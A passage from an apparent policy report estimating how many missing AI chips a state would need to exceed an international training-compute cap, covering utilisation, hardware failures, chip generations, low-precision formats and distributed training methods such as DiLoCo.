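An agreement would need to specify how to count operations, because the choice changes the number of chip-years by about a tenth. If the cap uses the simple rule, 35 per cent utilisation best describes what these two companies achieved, and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 91 H100-years. If it uses a fuller count, the figure is 38 or 39 per cent. Rounding to 40 per cent slightly underestimates the chips needed, which is the safer error when setting a tolerance.

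### What keeps chips below their peak

A chip reaches its peak speed only if it multiplies large blocks of numbers without pause. In training, it spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips or from its own memory.

Communication is probably the largest obstacle. Thousands of chips have to pass intermediate results to each other during every training step and combine their corrections to the model at the end of it. DeepSeek found that its chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating, so doing one after the other would have cut their output roughly in half. Its engineers rearranged the work so that each chip could calculate on one part of a batch while exchanging data for another. Even so, up to 20 of the processing units on each chip handled data traffic instead of arithmetic.

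DeepSeek's chips still spent some time waiting. Like Meta, DeepSeek placed different layers of the model on different chips, which pass data along in sequence, so some chips have nothing to work on at the start and end of each batch. This idle time took up 2.1 of the 19.9 seconds in a DeepSeek-V3 training step, or about 10 per cent.

Developers divide the model this way because of memory limits. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on one H100, and training also has to store corrections and intermediate results. Dividing the model creates traffic between chips, and an even division is hard to achieve. Meta found that the first group of chips in the sequence needed more memory than the others, while the last group had extra calculations that delayed the rest, so it gave each of those two groups one fewer layer. Developers can also save memory by discarding intermediate results and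 recalculating them when needed, as DeepSeek did for some operations. The repeated work takes chip time but doesn't count towards the FLOP of the run.

Failures also interrupt training. During the 54 days that Meta documented, training on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, and another 47 times for planned maintenance and changes. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. It counted 268 stops caused by faults in the GPUs and their memory, 54 by software bugs, and 35 by network switches and cables.

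One failed chip can stop all the others, because every chip needs the results of the rest before it can continue. The operators then have to find the faulty machine, replace it, and restart from the last saved copy of the model (a checkpoint), losing any work done since. Meta automated nearly all of this and needed significant manual intervention only three times. Its 466 interruptions took up less than 10 per cent of 54 days, so the average interruption lasted less than 17 minutes, including lost work.

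Faults that slow the run without stopping it can be worse. Meta warns that a single slow chip can hold back thousands of others and is hard to find. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training running through interruptions, cites a finding that network problems and competition from background tasks slow training by about 35 per cent on average. A slowdown of that size would take a cluster from 41 per cent to about 30 per cent.

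Smaller clusters fail less often, though not in proportion to their size. *TrainMover* reports an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs at Meta, and 2.7 hours for the Llama 3 run, which used sixteen times as many. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week while training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs. That team kept four spare servers for the 60 in use. A state training in secret would also have to take its spares from its unaccounted-for chips, so a similar reserve would add nearly 7 per cent to the number it needs.

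### How much utilisation varies between operators

Large operators now seem to lose less time to failures than Meta did with Llama 3. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 for Meta, based on its 419 unexpected stops. Faulty GPU computation was once the most common cause, but fell to fourth after the operators began aggressively isolating malfunctioning chips.

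*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, reports 97 per cent effective time over three months on 9,600 GPUs at ByteDance, despite 38,236 explicit failures. That would be one failure every three and a half minutes. A single job failing that often would be unlikely to reach 97 per cent, so the count may cover more than one job. The paper also reports 55.2 per cent utilisation for another ByteDance system, which trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs.

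Effective time of 96 per cent and a rate of 41 per cent while running would give an average of about 39 per cent, so 40 per cent looks attainable for a skilled operator in 2026. Leading developers have not published chip-hours for their largest recent models, and their averages could be higher. ByteDance's 55.2 per cent makes 50 per cent a plausible upper case, although it describes a smaller model and may not include stoppages.

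The evidence for low utilisation is older or comes from smaller projects. A 2024 survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, describes a run that should have taken about 25 days at its measured utilisation but took about 57. The chips were therefore productive for only 44 per cent of the time, so even a good utilisation of 45 per cent while running would have averaged 20 per cent over the whole period. The survey also cites Meta's training of an earlier model, OPT-175B, on 992 A100s (the generation before the H100), which was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks.

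New equipment and manual procedures also cause losses. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training models on a cluster that nobody had yet used in production, which made faulty GPUs more likely. Someone had to resubmit the job by hand whenever an error stopped it. The failures lengthened the training only slightly, but the team had a support organisation and could do its maintenance openly. A covert project might have trouble getting replacement parts or help from the manufacturer, and a few faulty machines can cause many interruptions. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, operators traced 37 interruptions to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days.

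The table gives the H100-years needed for each cap at four levels of utilisation.

| Training cap | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 | 107 | 80 | 64 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,600 | 1,070 | 800 | 640 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | 10,700 | 8,000 | 6,400 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 160,000 | 107,000 | 80,000 | 64,000 |

A poorly run cluster at 20 per cent utilisation needs two and a half times as many chips as an excellent one at 50 per cent. This difference is modest compared with the thousandfold range of proposed caps or the nearly eightfold range of multipliers for surrounding work.

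Under the IAEA's practice of assuming a well-prepared violator, the parties would use the 40 per cent column, or the 50 per cent column if they want a margin. Assuming a clumsy covert operation would lead them to accept more missing chips. If they assume 20 per cent and the state achieves 40, the agreement will tolerate twice as many chips as the state needs. The 20 and 30 per cent columns are more useful for judging what a particular state could do, where there is evidence about its engineers and equipment.

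### Errors that change the answer

The most common mistake is probably to take the wrong peak from the manufacturer's datasheet. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk that means "with sparsity". According to a hardware page from the University of Tübingen, the values without sparsity are half as large. Sparsity lets the chip skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern. Ordinary pretraining does not produce that pattern, so the relevant peak is about 989 trillion. An analyst who combines the larger number with 40 per cent utilisation will conclude that matching a 10²⁵ cap takes 400 H100-years, half the correct figure.

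The same datasheet covers two versions of the chip. The H100 PCIe, a card for ordinary servers, has a 16-bit peak of about 756 trillion FLOP/s without sparsity, roughly three quarters that of the version used in large training clusters. An inventory that records only "H100" could therefore overstate a state's capacity.

Number formats cause a similar confusion, because 1,979 trillion operations per second is also the H100's peak for 8-bit numbers without sparsity. DeepSeek did most of its multiplications in 8-bit form but reported utilisation against the 16-bit peak. Its 35 per cent utilisation would be about 17 per cent against the 8-bit peak. Either figure gives the right number of chips if the analyst uses it with the peak it was measured against. Combining 17 per cent with the 16-bit peak doubles the estimate, and combining 35 per cent with the 8-bit peak halves it.

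Analysts can also count stoppages twice. The 35 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B is based on total chip-hours, so it already includes the time Meta lost to failures. Multiplying it by 90 per cent effective time lowers it to 31 per cent and raises the estimated number of chips by 11 per cent. This adjustment is correct only for a rate measured while the job is running, such as Meta's 41 per cent.

The chip-hours and the FLOP count must cover the same training. Meta's model card also shows 39.3 million hours, which is the total for three models. Dividing the largest model's FLOP by that total gives a utilisation of 27 per cent, which is too low. DeepSeek's widely quoted 2.788 million hours include 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle and 5,000 for post-training, so they don't match a FLOP count for pretraining alone, although the difference is under 5 per cent.

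For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, an analyst might mistakenly enter the total parameter count instead of the active count. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, 18 times the 37 billion that are active. Entering the total would imply that its chips ran at more than 600 per cent of their peak, which is impossible, so the check against documented chip-hours will catch the error.

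## Allowing for chip generation and number format

A count of missing chips means little unless inspectors also know their type. At the same utilisation, an A100 does about a third as much work as its successor, the H100, and the next generation, the B200, does more than twice as much as an H100. Running for a year at 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 unaccounted-for A100s would do about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The same number of B200s would do 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the same number of Rubins, Nvidia's newest chips, would do 5 × 10²⁶, enough to match the largest training run of mid-2025.

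The name of a chip family isn't enough to determine a chip's speed either. Nvidia's Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200, but also the H20, a much slower version that Nvidia made to sell in China under export rules. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter article that estimates the country's total capacity, counts an H20 as about 0.15 of an H100. By that estimate, 10,000 missing Hoppers could be anything from 1,500 to 10,000 H100-equivalents.

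### Peak speed by chip

The table gives peak rates in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity. The last column gives the chip-years needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory | Chip-years for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 624 (integers only) | integers only | 80 GB | 25,400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 GB | 8,000 |
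| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 141 GB | 8,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 GB | 3,500 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 GB | 2,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 1,836 | none | 32 GB | 8,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 320 | about 670 | none | 64 GB | 24,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 600–760 | about 1,500 | none | 128 GB | 10,400–13,200 |

The H200 has the same arithmetic rates as the H100 in Nvidia's specifications, so its extra memory does not change its chip-years. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU* lists the B200's rates both with and without sparsity. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which also includes the B300 and GB200. The B300 matches the B200 in 16-bit and 8-bit work and is 50% faster in 4-bit. The GB200 is about 10% faster than the B200 in 8-bit and 4-bit work, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips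 to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank.

Without sparsity, a Rubin is nearly 1.8 times as fast as a B200 at 16-bit operations, according to Nvidia's figures. For a server with eight chips, Nvidia lists 36 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second with B200s and 32 quadrillion with Rubins, but only the B200 figure assumes sparsity. The Rubin figures are preliminary, although Nvidia says that manufacturers are already shipping Rubin systems.

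Rahman lists the 16-bit rates and memory of the Google and Huawei chips. The TPU v6e is a recent Google chip, though no longer the newest. Rahman puts Huawei's 910C at 600 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but ChinaTalk's conversion rate of 0.77 H100-equivalents implies about 760 trillion. IFP's comparison with the H200 gives nearly the same figure as ChinaTalk's. An analyst setting a tolerance should use the higher figure because it assigns more computing power to each missing chip.

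Estimates for the 910C's successor, the Ascend 910D, are less certain. In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) assumed, based on early reports, that the 910D would roughly match the H100. IFP had interpreted Huawei's own plans to mean it would have no chip comparable to the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Since the H100 and H200 have the same peak speed, the two views conflict unless the 910D falls short mainly in memory. If CNAS is right, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would need about 8,000 Ascend 910Ds for a year.

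Newer chips draw more power each but less for the same work. The table's per-chip power figures come from IFP's maximum power figures for eight-chip servers. The last column assumes 16-bit training at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Chip | Maximum power of the chip | Power per chip with its server | Power to do 10²⁶ FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 W | 0.8 kW | 21 MW |
| H200 | 700 W | 1.3 kW | 10 MW |
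| B200 | 1,000 W | 1.8 kW | 6 MW |
| Rubin | 2,300 W (reported) | 2.5 kW with the site | 5 MW |

The first three rows leave out cooling and other equipment outside the server. Nvidia says a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2,500 watts per chip. That is hard to reconcile with the 2,300 watts in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, because it would leave only 200 watts per chip for everything else. Nvidia may be assuming that the chips run below their maximum, so the 5 MW is a rough figure.

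### Training with smaller numbers

A computer can store a number in 16 bits, or in 8 or 4 bits with less precision. Numbers stored in fewer bits take up less memory and move between chips faster. The circuits that multiply them are also simpler, so a chip can do more multiplications at once. On the H100 and B200, each halving of the number of bits doubles the peak rate. But using fewer bits increases rounding error, which can make the trained model worse.

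If a run achieved 40 per cent of the peak in every format, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would take this many chip-years:

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8,000 | 4,000 | not supported |
| B200 | 3,500 | 1,760 | 880 |
| Rubin | 2,000 | 450 | 230 |

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit reduces the number of chips needed much more for Rubin than for the others, because Rubin's 8-bit rate is more than four times its 16-bit rate. An estimate that uses only 16-bit rates would miss most of what is new about Rubin.

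DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented large training run in 8-bit arithmetic. IFP describes 8-bit as the leading training format at frontier companies in late 2025, but also says that its adoption is still early and most models are trained in 16-bit. Both can be true if the leading companies switched first. A covert project with good engineers could also train in 8-bit, since DeepSeek published its method.

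DeepSeek's result also suggests that the full doubling from 8-bit arithmetic is hard to get. Its H800s, using 8-bit, averaged almost exactly the same speed as Meta's H100s, which trained Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit. DeepSeek-V3's design creates heavy traffic over the H800's slower links, which slows training, so 8-bit arithmetic probably still made the run shorter than it would have been in 16-bit.

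Nvidia's own marketing also suggests that 8-bit arithmetic speeds up training by less than peak figures imply. The H100's 8-bit peak is 6.3 times the A100's 16-bit peak, but Nvidia projected that H100s with a faster network would train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 up to four times as fast as A100s. The H100's 16-bit peak is 3.2 times the A100's, so if training sped up by that full factor, 8-bit arithmetic added only about a quarter. Halving the number of chips to allow for 8-bit arithmetic is therefore a reasonable cautious case for the H100 and B200, and the 16-bit figure is closer to what developers have demonstrated.

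Even at low utilisation, an 8-bit run on Rubin would need fewer chip-years than the 16-bit estimate. DeepSeek reached about 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak, and at that utilisation 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1,050 Rubin-years, roughly half the 16-bit figure. Nobody has published a comparable average for a large Rubin run, and it may be harder to keep such a fast chip supplied with data. Still, a tolerance that covers Rubin chips should start from the 8-bit column.

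### Does 4-bit pretraining work?

The evidence for 4-bit pretraining is much thinner. In 2025, Nvidia's researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters using NVFP4, the company's own 4-bit format. IFP reports no significant loss of quality compared with 8-bit training. Llama 3.1 405B has more than 30 times as many parameters, and rounding errors could have different effects in a longer run on a larger model.

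IFP knew of no flagship model trained in 4-bit as of December 2025. OpenAI combined 4-bit numbers with higher-precision ones in its gpt-oss models. Chips have to multiply a 4-bit number by a higher-precision one on their 8-bit circuits, so mixing the formats saves memory but doesn't use the faster 4-bit rate. Industry experts told IFP it was an open question whether developers could train large models entirely in 4-bit arithmetic.

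Nvidia's product plans are the clearest sign of progress in 2026. Nvidia now lists a 4-bit rate for training on Rubin, and projects that developers could train a model like DeepSeek-R1 on 15 trillion tokens with a quarter as many Rubins as B200s. Rubin's peak 4-bit rate is 3.9 times the B200's, so the projection holds only if training speeds up by nearly as much as the peak rate. Earlier experience with 8-bit formats makes that look optimistic, and the projection is weak evidence because it comes from the seller.

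Past number formats took three to four years to become widespread, according to Epoch AI data reproduced by IFP. Blackwell, the first Nvidia generation with 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, reached customers in volume in 2025. At the same pace, 4-bit training would become common in 2028 or 2029, when an agreement signed today could still be in force. The parties could leave 4-bit rates out of the first tolerance, but they should agree in advance to lower the tolerance if a developer trains a large model in 4-bit.

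### How a cap treats precision

A cap in plain FLOP counts every operation equally, however many bits its numbers use. The formula of six operations per parameter per token has no term for precision. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers reduces the number of chips needed to complete a run without changing its FLOP, so the parties would have to adjust the tolerance but not the cap.

A cap could instead weight each operation by its number of bits. US export controls already use a similar measure for chips, called total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. An H100 scores about the same in 16-bit and 8-bit, because it does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. Under such a cap, an 8-bit operation would use half as much of the allowance as a 16-bit one.

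A cap that weights operations by bit length would undercount 8-bit training, because an 8-bit operation contributes much more than half as much to training as a 16-bit one. A developer could do twice as many 8-bit operations under such a cap and end up with a more capable model. IFP cites research that found 7- or 8-bit formats gave the best balance between speed and quality. IFP also warns that the export measure gives misleading comparisons between chip generations, since few developers can yet use the 4-bit rates that raise the newer chips' scores. A plain FLOP cap avoids the undercounting, provided that whoever estimates the missing chips keeps track of the formats developers actually use.

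### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

H100-equivalents compare only peak arithmetic speed, so a chip's count also depends on the number format. This estimate uses 16-bit peaks, which make a Rubin equal to 4 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk follows Epoch AI in using 8-bit peaks, which make it equal to 8.8. The choice makes no difference for the A100, H100 and B200, because their peak speeds rise by the same factor from 16-bit to 8-bit.

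A definition that accepts either floating-point or integer 8-bit rates has a worse problem. Nvidia has cut back integer arithmetic on its newest chips, and a Rubin's 8-bit integer rate is only 250 trillion operations per second, so by that measure a Rubin would count as an eighth of an H100. A treaty that uses H100-equivalents should specify the number format and require floating-point rates wherever a chip has them.

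The memory on each chip sets the minimum number of chips needed to hold a model. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit format, so holding them requires at least eleven H100s, six H200s or three Rubins. The TPU v6e has nearly the same peak speed as an H100 but only 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 26 of them. Splitting a model across more chips adds traffic between them, so two chips with equal ratings may reach quite different utilisation on the same model.

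A single number can be a poor measure of a chip's usefulness. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's peak arithmetic speed, but its memory is fast, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for running finished models. The one-seventh figure is a fair guide for pretraining, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

Links between chips also matter less for pretraining than Nvidia's sales claims might suggest. Nvidia's fast NVLink connections join 72 Blackwell chips, compared with eight H200s, and the company has advertised Blackwell as 30 times better for inference. IFP attributes much of this gap to a demanding test in which utilisation fell by a factor of 3.5 as H200 clusters grew beyond eight chips. IFP adds that most training does not need such large groups, and DeepSeek's 35 per cent utilisation on H800s supports this. The B200's 2.3-fold advantage over the H100 in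 peak arithmetic is therefore a better basis for counting missing chips than the 30-fold claim.

Software is the largest uncertainty for Huawei's chips. IFP describes the Ascend line as less reliable than US chips, with software that malfunctions easily and is hard to repair, especially in large clusters. It reports that DeepSeek, under pressure from the Chinese government to use Huawei hardware, failed to complete a training run on it. DeepSeek had already managed a large run on Nvidia chips, so the problem was probably not a lack of skill. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese chips deliver their promised performance.

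One failed run doesn't show how well Ascends work for everyone, and software can improve without changes to the chips. At 20 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take between 21,000 and 26,000 Ascend 910C-years, twice the figure in the table of peak speeds. That is a useful estimate of what a particular state could do with the chips now. A tolerance meant to last for several years should assume 40 per cent, because the missing chips would still exist after Huawei or its customers had fixed the software.

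### Which chips are likely to be missing

Honest errors are more likely to involve older chips. Manufacturers sold these chips before anyone planned an inventory, and the chips have had more time to break, change hands or leave service. IFP found that leading developers used recent generations for frontier training for about four years on average. After that, owners have a reason to sell, and each resale adds another buyer whom inspectors must find. Hopper chips are reaching this point now, but in December 2025 they were still the main chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters.

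Newer chips should be easier to track. Buyers often order them in whole racks, the sales records are recent, and an agreement could require the chips to report their location. CNAS notes that Nvidia has reportedly developed technology that begins to make this possible. But newer chips are no longer scarce. IFP estimates that 3.1 million Blackwells were in place at the end of 2025, compared with about 3.6 million H100s, H200s and H800s, and Nvidia has kept selling Blackwells since.

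Deliberately diverted chips are more likely to be recent models. ChinaTalk assumes that smugglers took mostly H100s and H200s in 2024, because they have an incentive to move the best chips available. For 2025, it cites a Financial Times report that the B200 was the most popular smuggled model. A state preparing a covert run would have the same incentive, since better chips would let it use fewer machines and less electricity. A shortfall made up mainly of A100s is therefore more likely than one made up of B200s to result from bad bookkeeping, although A100s can still train a model.

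The type also matters more than the count when several kinds of chip are missing. Suppose inspectors cannot find 8,000 A100s and 2,000 B200s. The A100s equal about 2,500 H100s and the B200s about 4,550, so a fifth of the missing chips account for almost two-thirds of the missing capacity. Inspectors with limited time should look for the B200s first. If the type is not in the records, the cautious assumption is that the missing chips are the fastest the state could have obtained in that quantity. Making that assumption for every small discrepancy would cause many false alarms, which is a good reason to record the exact model of each chip from the start.

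### Old, broken and mixed chips

A chip that still works runs at roughly its original speed, so age matters mainly through failures. From Meta's Llama 3.1 training run, Rahman calculates one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, but he counts every unexpected stop. Counting only faults in the GPUs and their memory gives a rough rate of one per 79,000 chip-hours, or about 11 a year for every 100 chips.

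If each of these faults had destroyed a chip that could not be replaced, about 80 per cent of the chips would still be working after two years. Average capacity over the period would be about 90 per cent, so the project would have to start with 11 per cent more chips. A one-year run would need about 6 per cent more. These are probably overestimates, because a restart or repair can often return a chip to service. Repair may be harder for a covert project. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service smuggled chips and that nobody knows how well other engineers could repair them.

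If an estimate already includes spare machines, adding these losses would count them twice. Chips that fail outside a covert run can also distort the inventory. If their owner discards them without a record, they will appear to be missing even though nobody is using them. ChinaTalk's total does not subtract worn-out chips. Inspectors could avoid some of this confusion by requiring owners to keep failed chips until someone has checked them off.

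Missing chips will seldom all be of one type, and a large run can combine several types. The simplest way to divide the work is to give every chip an equal share, but the faster chips then sit idle until the slower ones finish. A thousand A100s and a thousand B200s total about 2,600 H100-equivalents, but with equal shares they would deliver only about 630. A developer can recover most of the difference by giving each type a share that suits its speed and memory. Rahman cites experiments that mixed hardware within a run without making the model worse, though in his own scenarios mixed hardware did no better than uniform hardware. The total for a tolerance should therefore include every type of missing chip at its full H100-equivalent value, even if the chips look too different to work together.

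## Allowing for a run split between sites

The figures so far assume a distribution efficiency of 1, meaning that every chip sits in one cluster. Missing chips may well be scattered, if only because they went missing in different ways, and a state might choose to leave them where they are. Exchanging data is already a large obstacle to high utilisation inside a cluster, and distance makes it worse. The added loss depends mainly on the links between sites. A few large sites on dedicated fibre would probably lose a few per cent of their useful computation. For many small sites on ordinary internet connections, estimates of the loss range from about a fifth to nearly everything.

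*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) recommends using "distributed" for training across several clusters and "decentralised" for training by many scattered contributors, which policymakers often treat as the same thing. A covert run could fall between the two, with many scattered sites but a single owner. Some of the best-known internet training projects guard against strangers who send in false results, which a single owner would not have to do.

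### Synchronised training over fast links

In ordinary training on many machines, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of data. Each group calculates how the parameters should change, then all the groups exchange these changes and average them. Every copy applies the same average, so the copies stay identical. The groups can be in different buildings, but they all have to wait for the exchange to finish before starting the next batch.

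Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates how long that wait would be for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, fifty times the highest proposed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. The example uses 3.7 million chips at 23 large sites, connected by 4,800 km of new fibre. Each batch takes about five seconds to process. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and sending the corrections for a 72-trillion-parameter model brings the whole exchange to about 220 milliseconds. Even if every chip stood idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres.

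Nobody has done a run like this. The closest precedents that Epoch AI mentions are Google's training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings and an Nvidia test with a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 km apart. The model in the Nvidia test is not much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, so the method looks plausible for the runs that matter here. Long links add points of failure and make the engineering harder, so Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus while they can get enough power for it. A distribution efficiency of 0.95 seems reasonable for a few sites with fast links. For the worked case, a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 90 days, it raises the number of H100s from 3,250 to about 3,420.

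The same method is far too slow over an ordinary internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Each exchange would take about eight days, and with about 235,000 exchanges the run would last 5,000 years.

### Training with fewer exchanges

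A family of methods called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", gets around this by exchanging data much less often. Each site starts with the same model and trains its own copy on its own data, usually for tens or hundreds of steps, without contacting the others. The sites then compare their copies with the shared model they started from, and average the changes:

new shared model = old shared model + step size × average of (copy − old shared model)

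With a step size of 1, the new model is the average of the copies. Developers often also carry over part of the previous round's change, which keeps the model moving in a consistent direction. Every site then replaces its copy with the new shared model and starts the next round. If a round lasts 30 steps, the sites exchange data a thirtieth as often as in ordinary training.

This method's weakness is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, because each learns from different data. The average of several good models can be worse than any one of them. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by training models of different sizes with up to eight copies. It compared their loss, a measure of prediction error, with that of ordinary training on the same number of tokens. A positive figure in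 the table means that DiLoCo did worse.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The performance penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger. From these results, Charles and colleagues predicted that two copies would beat ordinary training above a few billion parameters, and runs at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters confirmed the prediction.

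Loss falls very slowly as computation increases, so even a 1.1 per cent higher loss matters. In the ordinary runs, going from 1.3 billion to 2.4 billion parameters took 3.4 times the computation and lowered the loss by only 5.4 per cent. At that rate, eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model did about as well as ordinary training would have done with a fifth less computation. Epoch AI gets a larger penalty from the same experiments. It compares eight copies with a single DiLoCo copy, which does slightly better than ordinary training, and finds that the eight need about 1.5 times as much computation for the same result. If every further eightfold increase in copies multiplied the computation needed by another 1.5, then 10,000 copies would need about six times as much as a single copy, for a distribution efficiency of 17 per cent. This estimate extrapolates far beyond eight copies, and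 the trend with model size suggests that the penalty might be smaller for large models.

On fast fibre, chips do fewer operations because they have to wait. With DiLoCo, they stay busy and perform almost as many operations as they would in one cluster, but each operation improves the model less. A training cap limits the number of operations, so a state using DiLoCo would need hardly any extra chips if it only wanted to exceed the cap. It would need extra chips to get a model as good as one trained in a single cluster with the same computation.

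Newer versions of the method deal with uneven hardware. In basic DiLoCo, every site has to wait for the slowest one before averaging. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the copies train independently. It combines their updates as soon as enough copies have sent them, giving more weight to those that have processed more data. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that this lets a single run use two generations of its chips, the TPU v6e and TPU v5p. This is another reason to count missing chips at full value even if they are different types.

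### The largest run over the internet

The best practical evidence comes from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a 72.7-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by contributors who could join without permission. Training took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the largest run of mid-2025 but nearly half of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap. Each contributor was expected to have at least eight B200s. An average round combined the work of 16.9 contributors, which would be about 135 chips at eight each.

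Each round consisted of 20 minutes of separate training and about 70 seconds of exchanging and combining results, so the chips spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing. The figure for INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet project with a model a seventh of the size, was 82 per cent. Most of the improvement came from compression. Contributors sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each, and saved the rest to add to their next update. This made each exchange more than 146 times smaller.

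Utilisation, which is a separate measure from the 94.5 per cent, was much lower, at between 22 and 23 per cent. In each round, a contributor processed 30 batches of 192 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, or 11.8 million tokens. That takes 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at six operations per parameter per token. Eight B200s running at their 16-bit peak for the whole round, including the exchange, could have done 2.3 × 10¹⁹. Meta and DeepSeek averaged about 35 per cent. The network explains little of that difference. The fixed 20-minute window may have left faster machines idle, and a small project probably had less time to tune its software.

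The run also discarded nearly a third of the results submitted, which came from an average of 24.4 contributors per round. The organisers kept extra contributors to replace any that dropped out, and used a scoring system to reject poor or copied work. A state running its own chips would still need spares, but it could avoid most of this waste.

It is hard to tell how much the split lowered the model's quality. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most sensible ending to a passage, it scored 80.6 per cent against Llama 2's 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not fully controlled, because the models' data and training recipes differ. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and better data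 since then could easily hide a loss equivalent to 10 or 20 per cent of the computation.

The small size of internet runs is weak evidence of what a state could do. Epoch AI concluded that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably feasible, and that volunteer projects are small mainly because they can't gather enough chips. A state that already holds tens of thousands of missing chips doesn't have that problem. But while a 10²⁴ FLOP run would take twice the computation of Covenant-72B, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take about 200 times as much, so Covenant-72B is a much weaker guide to the larger run.

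### Rahman's estimates

Rahman has built the most detailed public model of what happens at larger scales. It multiplies together several penalties, each a number between 0 and 1:

efficiency = interval × compression × divergence × splitting

The interval penalty covers the drift between exchanges. It grows with the logarithm of the number of steps per round and is smaller for larger models. A model with 250 billion parameters that exchanges data every 50 steps keeps about 91 per cent of its efficiency. Compression reduces efficiency by about 1 per cent, based on Covenant-72B. Divergence, the loss from averaging many copies trained on different data, is usually the largest penalty, ranging from 0.90 to 0.15. The last penalty applies only when a model is too large for one site and the run divides its layers between sites. Multiplying penalties of 0.91, 0.99 and 0.40, for example, gives an efficiency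 of 36 per cent.

Rahman deliberately chose difficult scenarios, with internet connections of 100 Mbps, no more than 16 H100-equivalents per site, and runs of 740 days. Several results are for the GH200, an Nvidia chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but up to 144 gigabytes of memory. In the table, "cluster-equivalent" computation is the amount a single cluster would need to do the same training. "Quality-adjusted" computation also accounts for a badly proportioned model.

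| Target | Total chips | Efficiency | Cluster-equivalent FLOP | Quality-adjusted FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 H100s | 80% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 112 GH200s | 60% | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 544 GH200s | 37% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 1,616 GH200s | 26% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
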